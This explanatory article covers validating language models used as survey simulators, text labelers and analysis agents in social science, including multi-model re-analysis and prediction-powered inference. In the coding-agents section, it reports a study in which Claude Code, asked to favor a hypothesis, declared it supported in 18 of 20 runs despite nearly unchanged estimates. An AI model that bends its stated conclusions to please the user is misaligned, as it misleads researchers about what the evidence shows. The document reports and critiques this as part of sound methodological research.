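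When researchers use the same model as a measuring tool, its errors can reach published findings more directly. Social scientists now use language models to label texts and simulate survey answers, then analyze the results as data. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined papers in eight flagship journals that used models in this way. The models' measurements were often central to the papers' analyses, but the papers' checks on them were "inconsistent and limited."

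Without reliable human labels for comparison, a bias shared by several studies can go unnoticed. The audit does not establish how many published findings are false, since a poorly validated measurement can still be correct. Even a careful comparison with human labels may miss errors that matter for a particular finding, for example if a model is accurate on average but mislabels texts from one political party. Researchers can look for such problems by repeating the whole analysis with other models.

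## Re-analyses that test whether a finding survives a change of model

Researchers can check a finding by repeating the analysis with a different model, a different version of the same model, or a reworded prompt. If the conclusion changes, it depended on a choice that has nothing to do with the people under study. Findings from a single model are fragile when the model's answers vary too little, when other studies share its bias, or when the result appears only under one setup.

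### Small samples that look large enough

Researchers often use simulated participants to plan a study with real ones, and one thing they need to know is how many people to recruit. That depends on how large the effect is compared with the spread of people's answers. To compare the averages of two groups, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 15.7 / d² + 1

where d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. A study of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

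Suppose a message moves opinion by 0.1 points on a scale where people's answers have a standard deviation of 1. Then d is 0.1, and the study needs about 1,570 people per group. If a simulation gets the 0.1 points exactly right but its answers have only 24 percent of the human spread, as in the Singapore survey described earlier, d appears to be about 0.42, and 92 people per group seem to be enough.

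A real study with 92 people per group would detect the effect only about 10 percent of the time. The observed difference would have to be about 0.29 to reach significance, so any significant result would exaggerate the effect roughly threefold. The researcher would probably conclude that the message doesn't work, even though the simulation had predicted its effect exactly.

Lost variance can also produce false positives when researchers analyze the simulated answers themselves. Suppose a quirk of the model creates a false difference of 0.05 points between two groups of 200. If the simulated answers had the same spread as human answers, the standard error would be 0.1 and the difference would not be statistically significant. With 24 percent of that spread, the standard error is 0.024 and the difference is significant.

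Early simulations already had this problem. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated political opinions varied less than people's and that small changes to the prompt could greatly change the answers. *Position*, a 2025 paper by Anthis, Liu and colleagues that argues in favor of simulations, recounts this finding and also describes a game in which two players each choose a whole number from 11 to 20. Players receive that many points, plus 20 more if their number is exactly one below their opponent's. People's choices varied widely, with a median of 17, but LLMs almost always chose 19 or 20. A researcher studying how many steps ahead people reason would reach very different conclusions from the two sets of choices.

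### A shared bias that looks like replication

Suppose an effect does not exist, but 20 teams study it with the same model, whose bias adds 0.1 to every estimate. Each study has a standard error of 0.08, so an estimate of exactly 0.1 has a z-score of 1.25, below the 1.96 needed for significance. On average, about five of the 20 studies will still reach significance, and about 18 will estimate a positive effect.

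Pooling the studies gives a standard error of about 0.018 and a z-score of about 5.6. If the errors were independent and the effect were zero, a result this extreme would occur less than once in ten million attempts. It would look as if the studies had found a small effect that most were too weak to detect alone, when they had actually repeated the same error 20 times.

Using different models would have revealed the problem. If each team's model had its own bias, typically about 0.1 in either direction, the results would have a standard deviation of about 0.13. A reviewer would expect only 0.08 from the standard errors, so the excess scatter would suggest that the studies differed by more than chance.

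Switching models exposes a bias only if the new model doesn't share it. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared five open-source models with 193 people in a study of stereotypes about 50 identity groups. The models rated historically marginalized groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and historically privileged groups, such as white heterosexual men, more positively. The average distance between the models' and people's ratings was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline for variation within the human ratings.

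All five models also fell short of the researchers' standard for equal accuracy across groups defined by disability, race, nationality, language and socioeconomic status. Someone who replaced one model with another would therefore probably have found the same pattern and taken it as confirmation. People may soften the stereotypes they report to researchers, which could explain some of the gap between their answers and the models'. Even so, a study that used any of these models in place of human raters would get a different result.

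### The same 85 people simulated 252 ways

The easiest way to see how much a result depends on the setup is to have one researcher try many setups on the same data. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, used data from 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. One measures belief in a just world, the belief that people generally get what they deserve. The other compares people's gut feelings toward African Americans and European Americans. The two scores correlated at 0.26 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.45).

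Cummins then simulated the same people with nine models, varying the temperature or amount of reasoning, the demographic detail in the prompt, and whether the model answered the questions together or separately. A researcher could reasonably have chosen any of the 252 combinations. Among those that gave usable results, the correlation between the two scales ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Depending on the setup, a researcher could have reported that people who believe in a just world have a stronger racial preference, a weaker one or no particular preference.

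The setup that came closest to the human result used GPT-3.5 with detailed demographics and one question at a time. Changing only its temperature gave these results:

| Temperature | Simulated correlation (0.26 among people) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

Chance explains some of these jumps, since a correlation calculated from 85 respondents is typically off by about 0.11, but it can't explain most of the variation across setups. Even among the 31 usable setups with a temperature of 0, which removes nearly all randomness from a model's answers, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.37.

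The simulations look better when compared with predictions from a small human sample. Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into halves and used the correlation in one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulations. This mostly shows how imprecise a correlation estimated from 42 people is. The setup that most often predicted better than the human half included no demographic information, so it was hardly simulating those particular people.

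Picking the best setup in advance did not work reliably either. Cummins chose the setup that best matched half of the people, for whom the simulated correlation was 0.169 and the real one was 0.165. In the other half, the same setup gave −0.02 when the real correlation was 0.357, so the first match was largely luck.

In a second study, Cummins returned to the election survey that Argyle and colleagues had simulated with GPT-3. In the original simulation, the associations among characteristics such as age, churchgoing, party and vote correlated at 0.72 with the real ones. Cummins tried 66 setups on 500 of the same survey's respondents, and 53 produced enough answers to analyze. Across those 53, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The original result was therefore better than a typical setup produced, but not an outlier.

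The best setup in this study used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full background information. A similar setup had ranked in the bottom third in the first study, so a setup's success on one question is a poor guide to its success on another. Selecting a setup on half the data worked better here, and the correlation fell only from 0.88 to 0.80 in the other half. A likely reason is that each half contained 250 people instead of about 42.

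### Text labels that reverse a conclusion

Using a model to label real texts seems safer than using it to simulate answers, because people wrote the texts. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested this use on 37 labeling tasks from published studies. One task was deciding whether sentences in British party manifestos were economically left-wing or right-wing. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

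They tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with labels from 18 models, using at least five prompts for each task. A model led to the wrong conclusion if its labels produced a significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that they did, or reversed its direction. Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking," by analogy with p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one is significant. The term covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate ones. They measured the overall risk as:

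risk = (false positive rate + miss rate + reversal rate) / 2

The first rate applies to hypotheses where the human labels show no significant difference, and the other two apply to hypotheses where they show one. The risk was about 31 percent for the best models and 50 percent for the smallest. By this measure, the smallest models did no better than a program that ignores the texts and always reports no difference, which would also score 50 percent because it would miss every real difference and never report a false one.

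The 31 percent does not mean that nearly a third of published findings based on good models are false. The error rate approached 70 percent for hypotheses with p-values near 0.05, where changing a few labels can move a result across the threshold. A second team of human labelers would probably have reversed many of those conclusions too. Newer models may also do better than those tested, which included Llama 3 and GPT-4o. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human labelers disagreed, which made the task easier for the models than it would be in ordinary research.

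A researcher could easily manipulate a result on purpose by choosing among combinations of model and prompt. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference in 94.4 percent of cases. Chance could explain a figure this high, because there were at least 90 combinations to choose from. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of a false positive, at least one would produce a false positive 99 percent of the time. But chance alone would seldom reverse a real difference, and for 68.3 percent of the real differences, some combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction.

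Prompt wording explained less than 1 percent of the variance that the researchers could account for, compared with 21 percent for the nature of the task and 8 percent for the model's accuracy. A researcher who rewords the prompt a few times and gets the same answer has therefore learned little about whether the answer is right, although a dishonest researcher can still pick whichever wording gives the desired result. Agreement among human labelers was unrelated to the risk.

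The models' labels were less reliable for estimating the size of an effect than for detecting it. Even when the labels led to a significant difference in the right direction, the estimate was off by 41 to 77 percent on average, depending on the size of the model. Researchers can use a sample of human labels to find such errors and correct them statistically, but the correction makes real effects harder to detect.

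### Where simulations predict experiments well

The strongest evidence for simulation comes from experiments that show people different messages and compare their responses. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each message, then compared the simulated groups. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

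A version of this work has since appeared in *Nature*. According to Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology, it found that GPT-4 often ranked treatments well but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Both can be true because correlation ignores scale. If three messages have effects of 1, 2 and 3 points, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 are perfectly correlated with them.

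The doubling matters when planning a study's sample size, because a researcher who recruits enough people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the predicted effect will have only about a 29 percent chance of detecting one half that size. It doesn't matter when choosing which of ten messages to test, since doubling every prediction leaves their order unchanged. Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations mainly for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding promising ideas can matter more than avoiding false positives. Bickley also reports that combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that their errors differ somewhat.

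This success can be reconciled with Cummins's results, because Hewitt and colleagues needed only the average response to each message, while Cummins needed the simulation to show which opinions occur together in the same person. The surveys described earlier also found that models reproduce averages better than they reproduce individuals.

Other comparisons suggest that changing the model often preserves the direction of an effect but not its size. *LLMs in the Lab* simulated a math reasoning task and a social judgment task with ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. All three reproduced the direction of the human effects, but Gemini consistently overestimated their size and Perplexity came closest to the human data. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of political headlines, with or without AI feedback on the headlines' credibility.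 Some models reproduced the direction of the human results and the way effects varied between conditions, while others exaggerated or distorted the effects.

Older models could fail at tasks their successors did well. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked two OpenAI models to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the real effects, about the same as the 0.87 for 119 human experts, but GPT-3.5's correlated at only 0.07. A team would have dismissed the method if it had tested only GPT-3.5, and might have trusted any similar product if it had tested only GPT-4. Companies can also change or retire a model without notice, as Bickley points out, so a result may become impossible to check even if the paper names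 the model.

### Coding agents that vary the method

AI systems now also choose and run statistical analyses. If they all analyze data the same way, hundreds of studies could share one questionable decision. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested this on the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, which 73 human teams had already studied using the same data. The teams' estimates had ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

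Alizadeh and colleagues ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each on the question and compared them with 20 of the human teams. Each agent planned its own analysis, wrote and ran the code, and stated a conclusion. Each specification counted in the table is a combination of variables, countries and statistical methods. Similarity is the Jaccard index over 174 analytic decisions, so 1 means two specifications are identical.

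| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| No significant effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Immigration reduces support | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Immigration increases support | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Median similarity within the group | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |

No agent's specification exactly matched a human one, and most analyses in all three groups found no significant effect. Estimates were probably more stable than in the silicon samples because the agents analyzed real people's answers instead of generating the data themselves, although they could still choose a poor method.

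Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the variety of human methods and Claude Code exceeded it, which is true of the number of specifications but not of how much they differed. Codex's specifications were much more alike than people's, and Claude Code's were about as varied as people's. The two agents resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams, with a median similarity of 0.55 between them.

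Both agents left out Eastern Europe more often than the human teams did. Only 10 percent of Claude Code's runs and 5 percent of Codex's included it, compared with 25 percent of the human teams. Both agents' results also differed from the human teams' on a combined scale of support for social policy, possibly because the agents built the scale from a more uniform set of questions. If agents took over this kind of research, a finding that holds only in Western countries could pass many apparently separate checks.

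The researchers then tried to influence the agents. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy hardly changed their estimates. In another test, the researchers told them to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted that hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates again changed little, with the share of significant negative results rising from 18.7 to 26.0 percent. But the number of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. For Codex, that number rose only from 3 to 5.

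Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's shift mainly to plans that had no rule for deciding what would count as support. Their own counts suggest this explanation is incomplete. Only 12 of the 20 plans lacked such a rule, so at least six of the 18 favorable verdicts came from the eight runs whose plans had one. Without the instruction, no run with a rule had reached a favorable verdict. A written rule is therefore not enough unless someone also checks that the conclusion follows from it.

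The human teams never received a comparable instruction, so the experiment does not show whether people would have resisted it better. It also shows that a re-analysis should compare estimates as well as written conclusions, because two agents can report opposite verdicts from nearly the same numbers. A reader who sees only the verdicts will think that the finding depends on the analysis.

### How to run a multi-model re-analysis

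Cummins recommends that researchers decide before generating any data what they will use the simulation for, which human results they will compare it with and how closely the two must match. Cummins also recommends listing the reasonable setups in advance and reporting the results of all of them. A specification curve shows these estimates from smallest to largest, along with the choices that produced each one. Researchers who have human data can use one part to choose a setup and the rest to test it, provided both parts are large enough.

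The models should be likely to make different errors, and the benchmark tests suggest that choosing models from different companies is not always enough. Researchers should be able to save the weights of at least one model, so that others can repeat the analysis after the commercial models have changed. Researchers also need to publish the exact versions, prompts and code. When Alizadeh and colleagues had agents reproduce a published study, the agents matched its numbers reliably only after receiving the original code, partly because the paper had left out several decisions about preparing the data.

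The next step is to calculate the uncertainty using the right unit of analysis. Suppose five models each simulate 1,000 people in each of two groups and estimate an effect at −0.04, 0.05, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.31. The average is 0.12. If the analyst treats all 10,000 simulated people as independent respondents, with a standard deviation of 1, the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.16, which looks conclusive.

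But the estimates differ by far more than the sampling of simulated people can explain, so the analyst should treat the five models as five observations. The five estimates have a standard deviation of 0.13, which gives an interval from −0.04 to 0.28. Simulating another million people with the same models would barely narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of model.

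The pattern of disagreement can suggest its cause. If one model gives different results each time the prompt changes, the measurement is unstable. If each model is consistent but the models disagree, they probably have different biases, and only human data can show which is closest to the truth. If every estimate is positive but they range from 0.05 to 0.40, the re-analysis supports a claim about the effect's direction but not its size.

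Averaging across setups cannot remove an error that every model shares, although it came close to the human result in Cummins's 252 simulations, where the average correlation was 0.21 and the human correlation was 0.26.

### Why agreement among similar models counts for little

Even the wider interval in the example assumes that the five models' errors are independent. If any two models' errors have a correlation of r, the differences between models reveal only the part of the error that they don't share. For k models, the interval is too narrow by a factor of:

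√[(1 + (k − 1)r) / (1 − r)]

With five models and a correlation r of 0.5, the factor is about 2.4, and the interval from −0.04 to 0.28 becomes −0.28 to 0.52. As r rises, the models agree more closely and the result looks more certain, but the average becomes less reliable. The analyst can't estimate r from the models' results on the new question, because a shared error looks the same as a real effect. To estimate it, the analyst needs other questions with known human results.

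The same problem affects simply counting the models that confirm a finding. Suppose a model's analysis detects a real effect 70 percent of the time and reports a false one 30 percent of the time, roughly the rates for the best models that Baumann and colleagues tested. A researcher who starts out 50 percent sure of an effect should be 70 percent sure after one positive result. Five positive results from independent models should raise that to 98.6 percent, but if the five models always make the same mistakes, the researcher should still be only 70 percent sure.

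Disagreement between similar models is much more informative than agreement. Two models that share most of their errors should agree even when they are wrong. If a finding appears with one and disappears with the other, and the gap is larger than chance would explain, the finding depends on the small differences between the models.

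## Combining model predictions with human samples

Similar models can all give the same wrong answer, but people's answers to the same question will show the error. Researchers who have some human answers can still use a model's predictions. They can measure how wrong the predictions are on average by comparing them with the human answers, and then correct for it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named this approach and gave it a general form in *Prediction-Powered Inference*.

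### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of the public agrees with a statement. A model first predicts an answer for everyone in a large sample, using characteristics such as age and party. The researcher then puts the question to a random subset of these people and compares their answers with the model's predictions for them. The average difference is an estimate of the model's error, which the researcher subtracts from the average prediction for everyone else:

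estimate = average prediction for N people − (average prediction for n others − average answer of those n)

Say the model predicts that 62 percent of 5,000 people agree. For 500 others it predicts 61 percent, but only 52 percent of them actually agree. The model's prediction for the 500 is 9 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 5,000 is 62 − 9 = 53 percent.

The model can be wrong about many more people than the 9 points suggest. The 500 might divide like this:

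| | Person agrees | Person disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts agreement | 220 | 85 | 305 |
| Model predicts disagreement | 40 | 155 | 195 |
| Total | 260 | 240 | 500 |

The model is wrong about 125 of the 500 people in the sample, or 25 percent. Most of these errors cancel out, so its total is too high by 45 people, or 9 percent of the sample.

The method doesn't require an accurate model, but it assumes that the 5,000 and the 500 come from the same population and that the model has not learned from the 500 answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to medians and regression coefficients. For averages, the idea is much older, and survey statisticians call it the difference estimator.

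### How much weight to give the model

The corrected estimate has two sources of random error. The 500 people may be unusual in how badly the model misjudges them, and the 5,000 may be unusual in what the model predicts for them. If f is a prediction and Y an answer, the variance is:

variance = Var(f − Y) / n + Var(f) / N

An estimate from the human answers alone has a variance of Var(Y) / n. With thousands of predictions, the second term above is small, so the correction helps if the model's errors vary clearly less than people's answers. In the example, the errors and the answers vary almost equally.

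| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 62% | 60.7–63.3% |
| Human answers only | 52% | 47.6–56.4% |
| Full correction | 53% | 48.5–57.5% |
| Weighted correction | 52.5% | 48.6–56.3% |

The interval from the model's predictions alone is by far the narrowest, but it is centered on the wrong value. The full correction removes this bias but is slightly less precise than using the 500 human answers alone, even though the model predicts three out of four people's answers correctly. When predictions vary as much as answers and outnumber them ten to one, the full correction improves precision only if the correlation between the two exceeds 0.55, and in this example it is about 0.5.

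Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, dealt with this problem by giving the predictions an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = average answer + λ × (average prediction for N people − average prediction for n people)

A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The weight that minimizes the variance is:

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

If a model's predictions have no covariance with people's answers, its weight is zero and the estimate uses only the human sample. In the example, the weight λ is about 0.47. The model predicts 1 point more agreement among the 5,000 than among the 500, which suggests that the 500 are slightly less inclined to agree than the population. The weighted estimate therefore raises the human figure of 52 percent by about half a point.

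### How many people the predictions are worth

With the best weight, the gain depends on only two things. One is the correlation r between predictions and answers, and the other is k, the number of extra predictions for each human answer:

effective sample size = n(k + 1) / (k(1 − r²) + 1)

For 500 human answers, this gives:

| Correlation r | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
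| 0.1 | 503 | 505 | 505 | 505 |
| 0.3 | 524 | 545 | 549 | 549 |
| 0.5 | 571 | 647 | 664 | 667 |
| 0.8 | 735 | 1,196 | 1,365 | 1,389 |

Improving the model helps far more than adding predictions. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 5,000 predictions to 50,000 is equivalent to adding only 17 people. However many predictions are added, the effective sample size cannot exceed n / (1 − r²), where n is the number of people sampled and r is the correlation between the predictions and their answers.

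*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for the number of human answers that a planned study needs. When predictions are plentiful, the ordinary sample size is multiplied by about 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the predictions and the human answers. In the earlier example, a study of a message that moves opinion by 0.1 standard deviations needed about 1,570 people per group. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce this to about 1,180. If the predictions are uninformative, the formulas give the ordinary sample size. Researchers who treat predictions as if they were human answers will plan studies that are too small.

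A model that predicts the same answer for everyone adds no information to the human answers. If it predicts that all 5,500 people agree, the full correction gives 100 − (100 − 52) = 52 percent, the same as the human answers alone. This would have happened with the simulated Singaporeans described earlier, who called theft and bribery "never justifiable" almost every time.

Reduced spread does no harm by itself. If predictions follow people's answers but vary only a quarter as much, a larger λ can correct the scale. But the method needs predictions that reflect differences between people, and models tend to reproduce averages better than individual answers. A model that predicted the population's exact average for everyone would be useless for this purpose.

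### Why a bias shared by many studies disappears

Suppose a model overstates agreement by the same amount, b, wherever it is used. Its average predictions for the large group and for the people who also answered are then both too high by b. The method subtracts one average from the other, so b cancels out. The researcher doesn't need to know how large b is or what caused it.

Twenty teams can therefore use the same model without sharing its bias, as long as each team collects its own random sample of human answers. Their remaining errors come mostly from which people they recruited, and these errors are independent across teams. Pooling the twenty studies brings the average closer to the truth, instead of narrowing the confidence interval around a shared error.

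The teams lose this advantage if they all use the same published set of human answers to calculate their corrections. In the example, the estimate of the model's error has a standard error of 2.2 points. If twenty teams asked the same question and subtracted the same estimate, any error in that estimate would affect all twenty results, and adding more studies that used it would not average the error out.

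### Two designs that use the correction

In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) adapted prediction-powered inference to experiments and surveys with human participants. Human answers are the gold standard, and a model's predictions count as "potentially informative observations." Broska and colleagues also derived the effective sample size and a power analysis for choosing between expensive human answers and cheap predictions.

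Researchers usually run an experiment to estimate the difference between a treated group and a control group. They need human answers from both groups, because a model may exaggerate the treatment's effect even if it describes the control group well. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software with seven ways of making the estimate. Some use the model's predictions of how each simulated person would respond both with and without the treatment. Suppose the model predicts scores of 6 and 5.5 for one person and 2 and 1.5 for another. The two people's scores differ widely, but the predicted effect is 0.5 for both, so averaging the effects produces less noise than averaging the two groups separately.

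Their guide works through an example with a $5,000 budget, in which human answers cost $5 each and predictions cost one cent. Spending everything on people would buy 1,000 answers and give a standard error of 0.0595. The recommended mixture of 970 people and 7,500 simulated ones lowers the standard error to 0.0431, which would take about 1,900 people without predictions. But the example uses artificial data in which predictions correlate with answers at roughly 0.64 to 0.77. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka treat predictions as a supplement to human data because they consider silicon sampling unreliable as a replacement.

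Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced design-based supervised learning in 2023. It starts with the model's predictions for every item in a set, such as all the speeches given in a parliament. The researcher then samples items for people to label, and some items can have a higher chance of selection than others. The method compares the human labels with the predictions and weights each error by the inverse of that item's chance of selection.

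The weights can change the result considerably. Suppose a list contains 1,000 long speeches and 4,000 short ones, and people label 200 of each. The model overstates the share of hostile speeches by 20 points among the long ones and by 5 points among the short ones. A simple average over the 400 labeled speeches gives an error of 12.5 points. But each labeled long speech represents 5 speeches and each labeled short one represents 20, so the correct figure is 8 points.

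For the average of a simple random sample, this method is the same as prediction-powered inference with λ fixed at 1, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. The main practical difference is that design-based supervised learning needs known selection probabilities, which a researcher can guarantee when choosing texts from an archive, whereas the mixed subjects design needs the people and the simulated respondents to come from the same population, or weights that make them comparable. Jessica Hullman, in the blog post *Validating language models as study participants*, calls the sampling assumptions of design-based supervised learning slightly stronger.

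### Calibration and informal validation

Hullman and colleagues call methods like these statistical calibration and contrast them with "heuristic" validation, in which researchers show that a model reproduces some human results and then use it without correction on related questions. They may check whether the model's effects have the same direction as the human effects or correlate with them, or whether readers can tell simulated answers from human ones.

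Such checks can be much easier to pass than they look. In a 2025 study of 156 experiments in psychology and management, Ziyan Cui and colleagues found that models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. But depending on the model, the models also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. A check that counted only successful replications would have missed that the models produced significant effects almost regardless of whether people did.

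Hullman and colleagues draw on work by Ludwig and colleagues to set out two conditions under which model answers could safely replace human ones. The first is that the model was not trained on the study's materials or on others from the population of questions the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Otherwise, the model may be answering the tested questions from memory, in which case its success is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. Companies seldom publish their training data, so this condition is hard to verify for the leading commercial models.

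The second condition is that the model's errors do not distort the relationship under study, which they can do even when the average error is small. Suppose a model's predictions of charitable donations are $1 too high for supporters of one party and $1 too low for supporters of the other. If the two groups are equal in size, the average prediction is right, but the estimated gap between them is off by $2. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90 percent accurate biased a regression estimate by roughly 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

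To verify the second condition, researchers need human answers to the question they are studying. They can use those answers to correct the predictions directly, so they have little reason to assume that no correction is needed. Hullman and colleagues accept informal validation for exploratory work, such as choosing which of many designs to test on people, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

In *Synthetic social data*, Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025) compared uncorrected predictions with very small human samples. They had six models answer 15 World Values Survey questions about economics and well-being as if they were people from Argentina, Britain, China and the United States. They then drew random samples of the survey's respondents and recorded how often a sample's average was closer to the full human average than the synthetic average was.

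| Human respondents | Human average closer than synthetic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 60.8% |
| 16 | over 86% |
| 128 | 97.6% |

A model that does worse than two people can still produce moderately accurate averages. In the Singapore survey, the simulated averages were off by about 0.4 human standard deviations, which is also the standard error of the mean for six randomly chosen people. Unlike the model's bias, a human sample's error shrinks as the sample grows.

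Ivetta and colleagues also found that most demographic subgroups, some with only a few members, gave a better estimate of the overall average than the synthetic data did. They conclude that a skewed human sample is preferable to a model. This is plausible for questions on which people within a group differ widely, but it would be risky to generalize, because a sample of one party's supporters, for example, would predict a presidential election poorly.

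### Small gains in practice

Corrected estimates have so far been only slightly more precise than estimates from human answers alone. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13 percent. That gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 under the formula above.

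Even a gain of this size can save money. At the prices in van Loon and Kanopka's guide, the predictions, including those for the 10,000 human decisions, would cost about $1,100 and replace 1,275 human answers costing nearly $6,400. The saving is smaller if each participant makes many decisions for one payment, and this estimate excludes the time researchers spend on the method.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction on three questions, with only 100 human answers to each. One asked Americans what they had eaten in a day, which the researchers used to estimate average calorie intake. The other two asked whether people were better off than their parents had been, and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. Four fairly small models predicted the answers, using two kinds of prompt and two kinds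 of fine-tuning (further training on survey data).

| | Average error | Average change in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without correction | 35–86% | not applicable |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 7–19% | −43% to −32% |
| Weighted correction | 3–5% | +1% to +7% |

The ranges cover the four prompting and training methods, each averaged over the three questions. The paper's abstract gives the error without correction as 24 to 86 percent, but the 24 percent comes from a baseline that used no language model. That baseline used people's food intake from the previous day for one question and random answers for the other two, and on average it did better than all four methods.

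The combined method's drop to 3–5 percent came almost entirely from the human answers. The average weight on the predictions was 0.15 for the food question, 0.3 for the parents question and 0.05 for the court question. The largest gain on any question was 14 percent, so the 100 human answers alone would have had a standard error only about 7 percent larger. Krsteski and colleagues do not report the error of the human answers alone, which would have shown this directly.

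Some of the smallest gains may be due to chance. With 100 people, a useless model's predictions will typically have a correlation of about 0.1 or -0.1 with the answers, which would be a gain of 1 percent under the usual variance formula.

Better models or richer descriptions of the simulated people could raise the correlation, but only up to a limit, because people answer inconsistently. Suppose people's answers to the same question on two occasions correlate at 0.5. A model that predicted everyone's lasting opinion perfectly would correlate at only about 0.71 with either set of answers, so it could at most double the effective sample size. Labels for texts are usually less noisy than opinions, and Hullman warns in a blog post that researchers who simulate people should not expect the large gains seen in text labeling.

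Krsteski and colleagues also examined how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning the model and correcting its predictions. The error was lowest when 20 percent of the answers went to fine-tuning and the rest to the correction. The same answers cannot be used for both, because a model will look more accurate on answers it was fine-tuned on.

### When the human sample is very small

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic wrote that the weighted method would "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data." Their proof applies as the number of human answers becomes large. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the claim can fail in small samples, where predictions would be most useful.

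Researchers have to estimate the weight λ from the same few human answers. If the model is useless, the best weight is zero, but the estimate will be slightly above or below zero, which adds some noise to the result. With 20 human answers and normally distributed data, the variance is then about 5 percent larger than if the researcher had ignored the model. The method helps only if the correlation between the model's predictions and the human answers exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human answers.

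Using the answers twice causes a second problem. The weight is chosen to make the estimated variance small, so the usual formula always gives a narrower interval than the human answers alone, even when the estimate is less precise. In a test with protein data, where predictions correlated with the true labels at 0.81, the intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87 percent of the time, less often than intervals that used no predictions.

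Cross-fitting avoids the overconfidence. The researcher estimates λ in one half of the human sample and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Each weight is estimated from fewer answers, so the model has to be somewhat better for the method to help.

| Human answers | Minimum correlation | Minimum with cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
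| 500 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Adding model predictions to several hundred human answers will rarely make an estimate worse. With only 20 answers and a model as informative as the one in the moral dilemmas study, a cross-fitted estimate would be barely as good as one from the human answers alone.

### Unrepresentative samples and new populations

Many human samples in social science are not random. Psychologists often recruit students, and online studies recruit whoever signs up. A correction based on such a sample measures the model's error for those people, which may differ from its error for everyone else.

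Suppose 53 percent of the population agrees with a statement but 70 percent of students do, and the model overstates both figures by 9 points. If the human sample consists of students, the full correction still gives the right answer, because 62 − (79 − 70) = 53. The weighted version, with λ at 0.47, wrongly gives 62 percent, because the formula for the weight assumes that the students are a random sample of the population. If the model had instead understated agreement among students by 10 points, the full correction would have given 72 percent. The researcher cannot tell from the students' answers which of these situations applies.

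Weighting the sample to match the population can help if the researcher knows how the two differ. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Luke Guerdan and colleagues that combines such weights with a model of the answers and remains valid if either the weights or the model is correct.

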